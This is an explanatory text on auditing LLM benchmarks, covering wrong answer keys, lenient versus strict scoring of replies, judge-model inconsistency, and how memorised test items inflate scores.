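When there are too many answer keys to recalculate, models' answers can show which to check first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models and looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to give the keyed answer. GPT-5.4 judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions with a clear answer. It based its judgement on the opinions of other strong models, so the figure partly measures agreement between models.

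Disagreement between most models and the answer key is a weaker sign that the key is wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged cybersecurity test questions where most models disagreed with the key. An automated search for evidence then covered 998 of these questions and confirmed that 238 (24%) had wrong keys.

The scorekeeper game shows how both methods can fail. When the scorekeeper lied, all three models usually chose the wrong new option, so a majority vote would cast doubt on the answer keys. Those keys are certainly right, because a program set the values when it generated the games. The larger Qwen model also cleared fewer honest scorekeepers than the smaller one, a pattern that Land and Bikel treat as a sign of a wrong key. When models disagree with a key, that is a reason to recheck it, but not to change it.

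### Correct answers in the wrong format

A scoring program may reject a correct answer because of its format. Berriche and colleagues scored the same replies from one model, Primus-Merged, by two rules. The model got 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

Leaving unreadable replies out of the calculation can be just as misleading. Another model, Gemma-4, gave only 2 readable replies to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. It scored 100% on the readable replies but 0.2% on all questions.

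If the program rejects a correct answer to an earlier part of a probe, the probe fails the gate. If it rejects a correct conclusion, the model appears to have made a conclusion error. Nik Khah avoided unreadable replies by comparing the probabilities of two letters, but this does not work for longer answers. It also assigns a verdict even when the model would have started its reply with something other than those letters.

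A tester can check for format errors without asking the model anything again:

1. Save the full replies.
2. Score them with a strict rule and a lenient one.
3. Report how many replies were unreadable for each part.
4. Read every apparent conclusion error, or a random sample if there are too many.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models linked questions about sentences with several nested clauses and found scoring errors by hand. When asked what a doctor in one sentence did, a model answered "cross-examined", but the scoring program marked it wrong because the key had "cross-examine the lawyer". The program agreed with human judgement on 98.95% of the answers they reviewed, partly because it compared the meaning of answers that did not match word for word. On Claude's answers to the hardest questions, this step raised the program's accuracy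 from about 94% to 100%.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses a second model to read multiple-choice replies that a program cannot parse. Replies that neither can read do not count as wrong, but a tester should still report how many there were. A judge model also adds its own errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. To find out whether the wording of the instructions affects the verdicts, a tester therefore has to run each version more than once.

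### Probes seen in training

The probe, or parts of it, may have been in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the final answer can get it right without the earlier steps. If it has memorised only the separate parts, its accuracy rises on those parts but not on the new combination. The model may then appear to be bad at combining answers when it could never work out the parts.

Some models have memorised a large share of well-known tests. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), four models were allowed to keep writing after answering a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 80.1% of the problems in GSM8K, with their answers, although they were not in its prompt. When the researchers counted every recited problem as wrong, the model's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%. The lower score may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of those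 problems without having memorised them. Hosseini and colleagues also used GSM8K as the source of the school problems they joined in pairs.

Another test gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried this method on seven other models and found both false positives and false negatives.

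Given the first 80% of each question, the models exactly completed an average of 8.6% of 60 recent competition problems. Some of the models may have seen the older half of these problems, but the rate was still 6.2% on the newer half, which came out after all seven models. Many of the problems end in a standard phrase such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. Given 60% or less, the models completed none of them exactly. Reciting little is also only weak evidence that a model has not seen a test. Two models built from Qwen2.5-Math models recited almost nothing that other models could not also guess, but they may still have benefited from what the original models had memorised. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of each question, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and comparing the results with models from other families.

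A more direct test is to write new versions of the probe that require the same reasoning. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares scores on original questions with scores on paraphrases and on newly generated equivalents. A paraphrase may still trigger a memorised answer, so the new version needs numbers or facts that change the answer. It must also be as hard as the original. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on 89 programming tasks to 68.0% on modified versions, but some of that drop may have occurred because the modified tasks were harder.

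Familiar subject matter can help a model even when it has never seen the question. Madhusudan and colleagues compared ordinary sentences with strange ones of the same structure, such as one in which a mailman seats a waiter. When the sentences had six nested clauses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not reason first, it answered 81% of the easy questions correctly for ordinary sentences and 43% for strange ones. Such pairs can show whether a model works out an answer from what the text says or relies on what usually happens.

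The scorekeeper game uses arbitrary letters and made-up histories, so the models had little to memorise in 2024. But Nik Khah has since published the prompts and answer keys. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a newer model should generate new games.
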